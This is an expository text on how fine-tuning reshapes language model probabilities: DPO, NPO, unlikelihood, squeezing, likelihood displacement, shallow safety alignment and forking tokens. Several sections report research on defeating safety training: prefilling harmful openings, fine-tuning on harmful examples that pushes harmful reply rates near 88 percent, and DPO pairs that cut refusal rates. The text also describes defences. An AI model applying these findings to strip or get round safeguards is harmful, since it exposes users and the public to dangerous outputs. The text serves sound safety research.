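Another difficulty with fine-tuning is that the reward may not determine what the model learns. If a developer rewards text with a positive tone, the model could adjust as if people were kinder than they appear in its training text, or as if a law prohibited gloomy writing. Both changes make cheerful text more probable. The first should also make characters in the model's stories help one another more often, but the second could make them help less, since people living under such a law may not trust one another much.

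The formula for p\* is unambiguous because it assigns a probability to every text once every text has a reward. But training scores only a tiny sample of texts, so the network has to generalize to the rest, and two ways of generalizing can agree on every sampled text and still disagree on others. A prompt can be ambiguous in the same way, but anyone can read the words that the model received.

### Why higher rewards can go with lower probability

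The formula for p\* also implies a trade-off between a tuned model's rewards and how probable its replies were under the starting model. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, derived it by taking logarithms:

log p\*(y) = log p₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Now draw a large batch of replies from the tuned model and average both sides. The average of log p\*(y) settles close to −H, where H is the entropy of the tuned model, defined as the expected value of −log p\*(y). This leaves

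average log p₀ + average r/β ≈ log Z − H

The right-hand side is the same for every batch. If it equals −50 and β is 1, a batch with an average reward of 2 must have an average log probability of about −52 under the starting model, and one with an average reward of 5 must have about −55. Before tuning, the typical reply in the second batch was therefore about 20 times less probable than the typical reply in the first.

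The approximation improves as the batch size N grows. The chance that the batch average differs from the constant by more than ε is at most V / (Nε²), where V is the variance of log p\*(y). With V = 400, N = 100,000 and ε = 0.5, that chance is at most 1.6 percent.

Tan and colleagues tested the trade-off on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained for helpfulness with reinforcement learning. They sampled two replies to each of 1,000 prompts under 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Individual replies that were more probable under the starting model tended to have higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.38. When they resampled these replies into large batches and compared the batch averages, the correlation was −0.93. Higher temperatures gave less probable batches with higher average rewards.

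Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Among single replies, probability and helpfulness are positively correlated because a clear, ordinary answer can be both more probable and more helpful than a confused one. Batch averages must also satisfy the equation above, so the two averages can move in opposite directions.

The experiment supports the theory less directly than the strong correlation suggests. The proof concerns batches from one tuned model with fixed sampling settings. Changing the temperature changes the distribution, including its entropy, so the constant may change too. Reply length could also contribute to the correlation, because every extra token lowers a reply's total probability. If the reward model gave long replies higher scores, that alone would produce a negative correlation between batches of different average length. "Quality" here means the reward model's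 score, which might not match people's judgments.

The trade-off applies to any tuned model, even one trained without rewards, because we can use its probabilities to calculate a reward that would have produced them. This reward is β × log[p(y)/p₀(y)] plus a constant, so it measures only how much tuning raised each reply's probability. The trade-off is with quality only if tuning raised the probability of replies that people find better.

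### How far supervised fine-tuning shapes safety

Developers usually combine SFT with reinforcement learning, and the balance has shifted towards reinforcement learning. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a standard recipe from 2022 with one stage each of SFT, reward model training and reinforcement learning. By 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning had become the main part, as in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power used for all training after pretraining rises from 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026, though the later figures are projections.

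Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from 2026, found that how safely Gemini behaves is determined mainly by SFT, not by the stage that uses so much computing power. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only SFT on Gemini's own mix of examples, and compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through the later stages.

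Some tests measured how often a model gave unsafe replies to harmful prompts or refused harmless prompts that looked harmful. Others presented dilemmas and counted wrong decisions and signs that the model had detected the test. In a programming task, the model had to speed up an algorithm, and another model judged whether it had cheated. The researchers also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio. The two versions gave very similar results throughout, which surprised the researchers.

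Google DeepMind warns that the finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. Many of the problems that automatic judges flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms. The comparison also lacks scores for the pretrained models before SFT, so it can't separate the effect of the examples from that of pretraining. Similar scores would also be unsurprising if Gemini's later stages included little effective safety training.

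The result also doesn't mean that reinforcement learning had no influence on safety. Developers often use an existing model, called a teacher, to write the example replies for SFT. SFT can then pass the effects of the teacher's reinforcement learning on to the new model. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, found that a model's tendency to doubt that the year was 2026 came largely from its teacher. Replacing the teacher's replies that mentioned dates with another model's replies removed the tendency, but dropping those examples had almost no effect.

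## Lowering the probability of bad replies, and where that probability goes

Supervised fine-tuning makes bad replies less likely only as a by-product of making good ones more likely. A developer who has examples of bad replies can also train the model directly to make them less likely. Any training step that lowers the probability of a given output is a negative update. The simplest kind reverses supervised fine-tuning, changing the parameters to lower log p(bad reply | prompt).

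Log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so this plain penalty has no lowest value at which training would stop. It also doesn't specify which replies should become more likely instead. Researchers have proposed several losses that do have a lowest value, but each only partly specifies which replies those should be.

### Unlikelihood, DPO and NPO

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model always picked the most probable token, 43 percent of the short word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

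loss = −log p(actual next token) − α × sum over penalised tokens c of log(1 − p(c))

The penalty is zero when p(c) is zero, and α sets its weight. At each position, training penalised every token that had already appeared in the passage, except the actual next token. In another version, the model generated its own continuations, and training penalised the tokens in repeated phrases. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind substantially reduced the repetition. The penalty specifies which tokens should become less likely, but only the first term of the loss specifies one that should become more likely.

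Preference pairs provide a good reply to go with each bad one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses the earlier formula for the best distribution, rearranged as r(y) = β log[p(y)/p₀(y)] + β log Z, so that any model p implies a reward for every reply. DPO assumes that people choose the good reply y⁺ over the bad reply y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The two log Z terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

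gap = log[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)]

loss = −log σ(β × gap)

With β = 1, if the good reply becomes twice as likely as before and the bad one 25 times less likely, the gap is ln 50 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.020. The gap and the loss are the same if the good reply becomes half as likely and the bad one 100 times less likely. DPO therefore does not determine whether the good reply becomes more likely, and it does not directly constrain any other reply.

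Sometimes a developer has only bad examples, as in unlearning. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) drops the good reply from the DPO loss for this purpose. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) writes the resulting loss, NPO, as

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + ρ^β)

where ρ is the bad reply's current probability divided by its probability under the starting model. As β approaches zero, training with NPO becomes the same as training with the plain penalty. For any larger β, the loss can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this limit with preventing the collapse that the plain penalty can cause. NPO does not specify which replies should gain.

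### One step on four tokens

The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so when one token loses probability, others must gain it. Filtering, which removes a token and rescales the rest, raises all the others by the same factor, but a gradient step does not.

Suppose a model has four possible next tokens, A to D, and training can change each logit freely. A step of size 1 on the plain penalty lowers the penalised token's logit by 1 minus its probability, and raises every other token's logit by that token's own probability.

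| Token | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A | D removed, rest rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.890 | 0.743 | 0.808 |
| B | 0.150 | 0.087 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
| C | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0 |

Penalising D raises A's logit by 0.80, but B's by only 0.15 and C's by 0.04. After softmax, B and C have less probability than before, even though the penalty applied only to D. A's probability rises by 0.090, of which only 0.008 comes from D and the rest from B and C. Penalising A instead lowers A's logit by 0.20 and raises the other three logits, so B, C and D all gain probability.

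For small steps, an unpenalised token gains probability exactly when its probability plus that of the penalised token exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.664 here. When D is penalised, B's total is 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16, so B loses probability. When A is penalised, even D's total is 0.01 + 0.80 = 0.81, so D gains probability.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the most probable unpenalised token always gains probability. The other unpenalised tokens lose more when the distribution is more peaked and when the penalised token was already unlikely. The rule above explains both conditions, since a peaked distribution has a large sum of squares and a rare penalised token adds little to the other side of the comparison.

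Training against one first token of a reply can also lower the probability of another and raise that of the most likely one. In the example tree, "Well" had the riskiest continuations. One training step against "Well" lowers its probability from 0.10 to 0.03, but also lowers "Sorry" from 0.30 to 0.26 and raises "Sure" from 0.60 to 0.71. If the risk of a bad reply after each first token stays the same, the share of bad replies falls only from 9.3 to 8.2 percent.

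Ren and Sutherland use squeezing to explain why good and bad replies both become less probable during DPO training, as several teams had found. They tracked many variants of these replies, and none of them gained probability either. Developers often take preference pairs from people or from other models (off-policy data). The model may give both replies in such a pair very little probability, and squeezing is strongest when training penalises a reply that is already unlikely. Replies sampled from the model itself (on-policy data) usually start out more probable.

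DPO doesn't squeeze at every position. At the first token where the two replies differ, it raises the good token's logit and lowers the bad token's, so the good token would always gain probability if each logit could be adjusted independently. After that token, DPO penalises the rest of the bad reply in contexts that don't occur in the good reply, so nothing there offsets the penalty. These effects can spread to other contexts because the network uses the same parameters in all of them.

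*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test in which the researchers sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a model with 0.5 billion parameters. They then ran DPO with five correct answers as good replies and five incorrect ones as bad replies. As intended, the correct answers became more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. However, the model's most probable reply, which was in neither set, also became more probable. If such a reply is wrong, DPO can reinforce a mistake that the model already makes.

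### How hard each loss pushes

On a single token, unlikelihood and the plain penalty push the logits in the same direction but with different strengths. The table compares the strengths of all four losses, with α = 1 for unlikelihood.

| Loss | Strength of the push against the bad output | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 1 | Which outputs gain |
| Unlikelihood | p / (1 − p) | Which tokens gain, apart from the actual next one |
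| NPO | 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β) | Which replies gain |
| DPO | β × σ(−β × gap) | Whether the good reply gains, and what happens to all other replies |

For token D, with probability 0.01, unlikelihood is 99 times weaker than the plain penalty, so it causes almost no squeezing. For token A, it is 4 times stronger. NPO weakens as the bad reply becomes less likely. With β = 1, it has only 0.02 times the strength of the plain penalty once the reply is 100 times rarer than under the starting model. Because NPO compares the reply's probability with that starting value, even a reply that was unlikely from the start is first penalized at full strength.

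DPO's push weakens as the gap grows, no matter how rare the bad reply already is. At a gap of ln 50, the push falls to 4 percent of its starting strength with β = 1, but only to 81 percent with β = 0.1. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives". These are bad replies whose loss is already small, but DPO often keeps pushing too hard on them.

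Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, therefore multiply the bad reply's term in the loss by a gate:

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the bad reply's tokens. At s = 0.30 the gate is almost exactly 1, so the term is practically unchanged. At s = 0.10 the gate halves the term, and at s = 0.02 it reduces the term to less than 2 percent of its original size. The table shows the paper's results for a model with 410 million parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. The figures are average changes in log probability, and those for bad replies were calculated by subtracting the published margins.

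| Method | Good replies | Bad replies | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO after extra supervised fine-tuning | −12.20 | −21.06 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift, which weakens the bad reply's term for all pairs | −10.60 | −25.41 | −25.07 |
| IPO, a different preference loss | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO, which steers implied rewards towards fixed targets | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
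| Gated DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

A change of −11.90 means ordinary DPO made the typical good reply about 150,000 times less probable. Extra supervised fine-tuning, Ren and Sutherland's own remedy, didn't help the good replies in this test. Gating did help them, but Cal-DPO helped nearly as much without a gate. Mouiche and Bahi found similar benefits from gating in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and report that gated versions also did better in pairwise comparisons of replies. Gating is a drawback if the developer wants bad replies to be as rare as possible, because it stops pushing their probability down once they are uncommon.

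*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled replies to the same prompt. It defines a per-token score that can identify harmful updates before they are applied.

### When the good reply loses probability

The theory of the best distribution does not predict that good replies might become less likely. Huang, in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*, divides a model's starting distribution into an "aligned" part and an "unaligned" part, and concludes that at the optimum, probability always moves from the unaligned part to the aligned part if rewards broadly match this division. That result assumes a reward for every possible reply, whereas a preference pair covers only two replies.

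Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied how training on such pairs can fail. They call it likelihood displacement when the DPO loss improves while good replies become less probable on average. Displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good replies, such as other spellings of the same answer, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

In their simplest trials, each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed, and the answers were one token long. The researchers first did a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time, for ten prompts. Training OLMo-1B to favour "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The same training in Gemma-2B cut "No" from 0.65 to 0.44, and variants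 of "yes" gained. Training Llama-3-8B to favour "Yes" over "No" cut "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went mostly to "yes" in lower case or after a space.

Squeezing on free logits cannot explain these one-token results, since the good token would always gain. Razin and colleagues attribute them to how a network computes its logits. The network turns the context into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and compares it with a fixed-length list for each token. The logits of tokens with similar lists tend to move together.

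Suppose each token has a position on a single scale, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. A token's logit is a constant plus its position times a number h, which the network computes from the prompt. The only way to raise "No" relative to "Never" is to lower h. If h falls by 1, the logit of "Never" falls by 2, the logit of "No" falls by 1, and the logit of "Yes" rises by 1.

| Token | Before | After |
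|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| "Never" | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| "Yes" | 0.10 | 0.47 |

"No" is now 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, so the DPO loss has improved. But "Yes" is almost as likely as "No". Real models use thousands of numbers per token instead of one, which gives training more ways to separate similar words, but the trials show that the problem can still occur.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two replies to each of a set of unsafe requests. A judge model identified the refusals, and the researchers marked these as better. When both replies or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the better one. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4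 to 33.4 percent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training.

For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both replies were refusals. Such a pair contains no information about whether to refuse, and training on it penalises one refusal while rewarding another that the network represents in much the same way. The models generated these replies themselves, so on-policy data alone does not prevent displacement.

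To find the responsible pairs, the researchers add up the hidden embeddings along the good reply to get a list a, and along the bad reply to get a list b. Their similarity score is

score = a·b − a·a

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Jian and colleagues derive a condition of the same form, with gradients in place of hidden embeddings, for when a DPO step makes the good reply less probable. On a general preference dataset, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Groups with higher scores always lost more probability on their good replies, while for the lowest-scoring groups those replies gained. How many edits it takes to turn one reply into the other did not predict displacement, so two replies can look different to a reader and still be too similar for the network.

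The researchers then kept only the 5 percent of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again. Adding a supervised loss on the good replies also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less. Another set of pairs, labelled by people and with replies from many models, caused no displacement.

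Most of the discarded pairs had either two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on only the pairs of two non-refusals also reduced refusals, so removing only the pairs of two refusals would not have been enough to prevent the drop.

### Penalising wrong answers alone

Despite these failures, a model can improve when training only penalises mistakes. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The models sampled eight solutions per problem, and a program checked the final answers. One version of training used only the correct solutions and raised their probability, while another used only the incorrect ones and lowered theirs.

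The researchers measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Penalising wrong solutions alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every k they tried, up to 256, and often matched or beat standard methods that also reward correct ones. Rewarding correct solutions alone improved the model's first attempt but made it worse than before training when it had more than eight attempts, because its solutions became less varied.

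The researchers turned off Qwen3-4B's mode for writing out long reasoning. Training on wrong solutions alone then raised its first-attempt accuracy on a standard test to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it reached with that mode on. Training on correct solutions alone did not improve its accuracy.

These two kinds of training have the same goal when averaged over all possible solutions. The total probabilities of correct and incorrect answers add up to one, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. The different results must come from how training approximates that average with a few samples.

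Suppose a model gives two correct answers a probability of 0.30 each and a wrong one 0.40. If the model samples the first correct answer, a step of size 1 that rewards that answer raises its probability to 0.55 and lowers the other correct answer's to 0.20. If the model samples the wrong answer, a step that penalises it lowers its probability to 0.21 and raises each correct answer's to 0.39.

This is the favourable case from the four-token example, where penalising the most probable token raised the probabilities of all the others. On-policy sampling makes this case common because a wrong token with a probability of 0.01 comes up in only about one sample in a hundred, so training rarely penalises it. Off-policy data can contain that token far more often than the model would generate it.

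The removed probability still goes mainly to outputs that were already likely. Zhu and colleagues say that the method refines existing knowledge and does not introduce new behaviour. In the four-token example, penalising A raises B from 0.150 to 0.198 but D only from 0.010 to 0.011, so the step helps much more if B is the right answer than if D is. If B is also wrong, it becomes more common until training samples and penalises it too. The experiments therefore support negative-only training where a reliable check exists and the model already produces right answers reasonably often. They don't show that it would work for open-ended requests, where no program can tell good replies from bad.

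*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reviews evidence that a model learns much more from wrong answers that are near misses than from random mistakes, and trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. A near miss is useful because it contains an error that the model might really make. The similar pairs found to cause displacement may lack such an error, since two refusals can differ only in wording. A near miss could still cause displacement in DPO if the network represents the right and wrong solutions almost identically.

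### Whether prohibitions are easier to specify than preferences

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues from such results that developers should concentrate on what people reject. Whether one reply is better than another depends on who is asking, what they know and need, and many interacting qualities. A comparison reduces all of this to a single choice, so models can learn a superficial feature that tends to go with being chosen, such as agreeing with the user.

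Cheng thinks errors are easier to define. A reply either contradicts itself or it doesn't, and the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany is false in any context. Prohibitions also accumulate, because adding one never allows a reply that an earlier one ruled out. He argues that with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining reply would be acceptable. He presents no new experiments and accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples.

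The claim about accumulation is correct for filtering but not for training. Each additional filter removes replies and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so no prohibited reply can return. In training, a later update can raise the probability of a reply that an earlier update penalised, just as penalising "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" in the trials by Razin and colleagues. When training only penalises replies, the model's existing distribution largely determines which replies replace the prohibited ones.

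Many prohibitions also depend on context. The same chemical facts may be dangerous in one conversation and necessary in another, so deciding whether a reply breaks the rule against dangerous instructions requires some of the same judgment that makes preferences difficult. A model that refuses every request breaks none of the prohibitions Cheng lists, so developers also need examples of useful replies. His argument is strongest for errors that a program or a person can check without weighing other goals, such as wrong answers in arithmetic.

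### Squeezing over a whole training run

The four-token calculation covers a single training step, but real training takes many, and most methods raise the probability of good replies as well as lowering that of bad ones. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) doubt that squeezing explains what happens over a whole training run.

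The researchers saved each model at intervals during training and collected replies from the finished version. For every saved version, they divided the next update into a part that raises the probability of good replies and a part that lowers the probability of bad ones. They calculated whether each part, taken alone, would make the finished model's replies more or less probable. If lowering the probability of bad replies steadily moves a model towards its final behaviour, the second part should make the finished model's replies more probable throughout training.

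They found this for NPO, which uses only bad examples. The results for DPO depended on the prompts. On prompts like those used in training, the positive updates, which raised the probability of good replies, accounted for most of the steering, and the negative updates had no clear effect in that direction. On related prompts from another dataset, the negative updates pushed the model away from the final replies early in training and towards them later, while the positive updates did the reverse.

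Wang and colleagues also tested two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO. In both, positive updates pushed the model towards the final replies and negative updates pushed it away from them. They suggest that the negative updates keep the model trying alternatives. The measurements fit this explanation but don't show that the alternatives were better.

These results limit how much squeezing can explain, but they don't refute it. The single-step calculation is still correct, and the losses of probability that Ren and Sutherland measured were real. However, if squeezing were the main effect in DPO, negative updates should have pushed the model towards its final replies on familiar prompts, because those replies consisted of its most probable tokens. Wang and colleagues chose their settings to keep training stable, so squeezing may matter more in runs that go wrong.

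An update that pushes away from the final replies can still be useful. When the researchers removed the negative updates early in DPO, or the positive ones late, judges preferred the resulting models less often. They then tried a version of DPO that gives most weight to good replies at first and gradually shifts that weight to bad ones. This version had higher average win rates than ordinary DPO for every model they tested, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters.

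## Where in a reply the probabilities change

A reply's probability is a product with one factor per token, so training can make a bad reply rare by changing a single factor. Suppose training changes only the first token of the example tree, to "Sorry" with probability 0.98, "Sure" with 0.015 and "Well" with 0.005. The share of bad replies falls from 9.3 percent to

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.015 × 0.10 + 0.005 × 0.30 = 0.0128

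or about 1.3 percent. Anyone who only counted bad replies would see a sevenfold improvement. But a reply that does begin with "Well" is still bad 30 percent of the time, and the total can never fall below 1 percent, which is the risk after "Sorry".

The KL divergence between two distributions over paths is the sum of the average divergences at each position. Changing only the opening produces a divergence of 1.09 from the original model, all of it at the first token. The ideal reweighting of the tree, which left 0.5 percent of replies bad, produces a divergence of only 0.077, about 95 percent of it after the first token.

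### How far into a reply safety training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where real safety training makes its changes. They compared the base and chat versions of two models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. For 330 harmful requests, they had a model without working safeguards write an answer, and gave each answer to both versions one token at a time. At each position k they computed

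KL(k) = KL(p_chat(next token | request, first k − 1 tokens), p_base(next token | the same text))

The chat model's next-token predictions diverged from the base model's far more for the first few tokens of a harmful answer than for later ones, where the two models predicted much the same thing. Safety training of this kind therefore protects less when the model doesn't write the opening of the reply itself.

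Beginning a reply with a refusal prevents most harmful replies, even in a model with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the requests, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers began its reply with "I cannot", that fell to 16.4 percent, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1 percent. For Gemma the figures were 85.4, 8.7 and 1.0 percent. Both models had already learned in pretraining that a writer who starts to refuse seldom goes on to help. Fine-tuning could get most of the benefit by making such openings common, and the chat version of Llama-2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases.

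Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training stops there. First, people who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Second, reinforcement learning scores the model's own samples, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces anything else to penalise. In the altered tree, 1,000 samples would contain about five replies that begin with "Well", and one or two of those would be bad. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the model learns little from the later tokens of a refusal, even when training includes the whole refusal. A later word that already has probability 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01 on its logit, compared with 0.70 for "Sorry" in the earlier example.

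Even in an ideal model, it would be reasonable for the changes in probability to be somewhat concentrated at the start of a reply. If every continuation of an opening is equally bad, the best distribution makes that opening rare and keeps the relative probabilities of its continuations the same. The probabilities of later tokens change only if the reward or the training examples distinguish a reply that stops after the opening from one that carries on.

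Qi and colleagues therefore wrote examples that make this distinction. They trained the chat version of Llama-2 further on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the request. Otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, even mid-sentence. They computed the loss only on the refusal. To keep the rest of the model's behaviour the same, they also included ordinary instructions paired with the model's own replies from before this training.

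| Tokens of a harmful answer already in place | Harmful continuations before | Harmful continuations after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The success rates of two other kinds of attack also fell on the same set of requests, from 36.5 to 18.4 percent and from 54.9 to 11.3 percent. Scores on knowledge, mathematics and code hardly changed, and a score for following instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5. The divergence at later positions rose as well, but Qi and colleagues point out that KL divergence measures the size of a change, not its direction, so the table is the better evidence. However, the table stops at 40 tokens, which is within the range the examples covered.

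The deeper training did not protect the model against someone who fine-tuned it on harmful examples. Such fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens of a reply the most. On the original chat model, six steps with 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. The researchers then tried a loss that holds the first five tokens close to their starting distribution and leaves later tokens fairly free. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples with this loss, 4.6 percent of replies were harmful, compared with 88.9 percent under the ordinary loss. Even with harmless data, summaries of conversations, ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful rate to 23.4 percent, while the constrained loss kept it at 3.2 percent and produced summaries that scored almost as well. The constrained loss preserves shallow safety training without deepening it, and it works only where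 the developer controls the fine-tuning.

### Recovery later in a reply

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and later results are more mixed. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that chat models from many families, including gpt-oss and DeepSeek, still carry an internal signal that the text is harmful, even deep into a harmful reply. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply and read the network's internal state there. This state separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the reply had gone, while the state at the last ordinary token did not separate them well. Inserting the marker also made the models refuse. The models apparently contained the information needed to stop but did not use it when continuing without the marker.

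Training can change the later tokens directly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much rarer training makes each token of an unsafe reply:

δ(t) = log p_before(token t | earlier text) − log p_after(token t | earlier text)

Between positions 20 and 100, δ averaged 3.3 after standard DPO, making the typical unsafe token about 27 times less probable. After a version of DPO that trains in planned stages, δ averaged 9.0, making the token about 8,100 times less probable. Even standard DPO lowered probabilities well past the opening here. However, δ is measured on one fixed wording, so the lost probability may have gone to another unsafe wording instead of a refusal.

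*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that, after training, models that write out their reasoning before answering diverged strongly from the starting model on safety prompts, throughout both the reasoning and the answer, but very little on general prompts. This measure, too, shows how much the probabilities changed but not which outputs became more likely. Together with the recovery examples, the result suggests that shallowness comes from particular training data and methods and that fine-tuning can avoid it.

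### The branching factor

Fine-tuning narrows the openings of ordinary replies too. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens:

B = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole replies, and N is their length in tokens. A model that chose evenly among four tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4. The first token of the example tree has an entropy of 0.898, which gives exp(0.898) = 2.45 effective choices. After the change to the opening alone, the first token has 1.12 effective choices.

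Computing H exactly would require going through every possible reply, so the researchers sampled 50 replies per prompt, leaving out the least likely tokens at each step. They averaged the entropy at each position for short replies, and averaged −log p over the sampled tokens for long ones. The second average gets closer to the first as replies get longer.

Base models from the Llama family usually had a branching factor two to five times that of their tuned versions. At the start of a reply, the gap could be as wide as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. The effective number of replies is the branching factor raised to the power of the reply's length in tokens, so small differences compound. For 100 tokens, a branching factor of 2.4 gives about 10³⁸ replies, and one of 1.2 gives about 83 million.

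The branching factor also tends to fall as a reply goes on, in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again. They conclude that the branching factor falls because the model conditions on what it has already written, and that tuning sets how low it starts and how steeply it drops at first.

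Supervised fine-tuning and the training that follows it both contribute to the narrowing, and which contributes more depends on the model. On a story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor of one publicly released model from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning then cut it to 2.17. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the drop was 42.3 percent from supervised fine-tuning and 20.5 percent from DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter version, it was 14.9 percent from supervised fine-tuning and 25.6 percent from DPO.

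Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly steers a model toward text that the base model can already produce and in which few next tokens are likely at each step. They had the base version of Llama-3-70B write replies, but wherever it gave no next token a high probability, a much smaller tuned model supplied one word. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. Part of that drop may be automatic, because the small model took over exactly where the large one's probabilities were most spread out. The result still agrees with the refusal test, in which a few opening words made base models behave much like tuned ones.

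### Single tokens that decide the outcome

A reply's average branching factor can be close to 1 even if the answer depends on one uncertain token. If 99 tokens of a 100-token reply are certain and the other is an even choice between two, the average is 2^(1/100) ≈ 1.007.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) defines a forking token as one that would lead to a very different outcome if the model replaced it with a likely alternative. The first token of the example tree is a forking token because it changes the risk of a bad reply from 9.3 percent to 1, 10 or 30 percent, depending on which token the model picks.

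To find forking tokens, the researchers generated one reply and went through it position by position. At each position they took every alternative with a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. Weighting these by probability gives the outcome distribution at that position:

outcomes at t = sum over tokens w of p(w | text so far) × outcomes after w

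A statistical test then looked for positions where this distribution changed abruptly.

For one question, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and the probability became concentrated on Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. In a word problem about electricity use, a seemingly minor difference in how the model wrote an opening parenthesis changed the most likely answer from $3,528 to $504.

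The test detected at least one abrupt change in 27 to 43 percent of replies to mathematics and knowledge questions, and in 63 percent when the task was to join the last letters of four names. It detected none for simple coin-flip puzzles and few for stories. Even if forks are rare, the chance of at least one grows with the length of the reply, as does the chance of an unsuitable token in plain sampling. The researchers estimated that the average chance of avoiding every fork was between 13 and 33 percent, depending on the task.

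These figures come from 30 questions per task and an old model, and the method uses about a million tokens for each reply analysed. But the reason for forks applies to other models too. Each token a model samples becomes part of its context, so a model that samples "hole" instead of "hotel" may continue the story in a hole, whereas a person who misspoke would correct the word.

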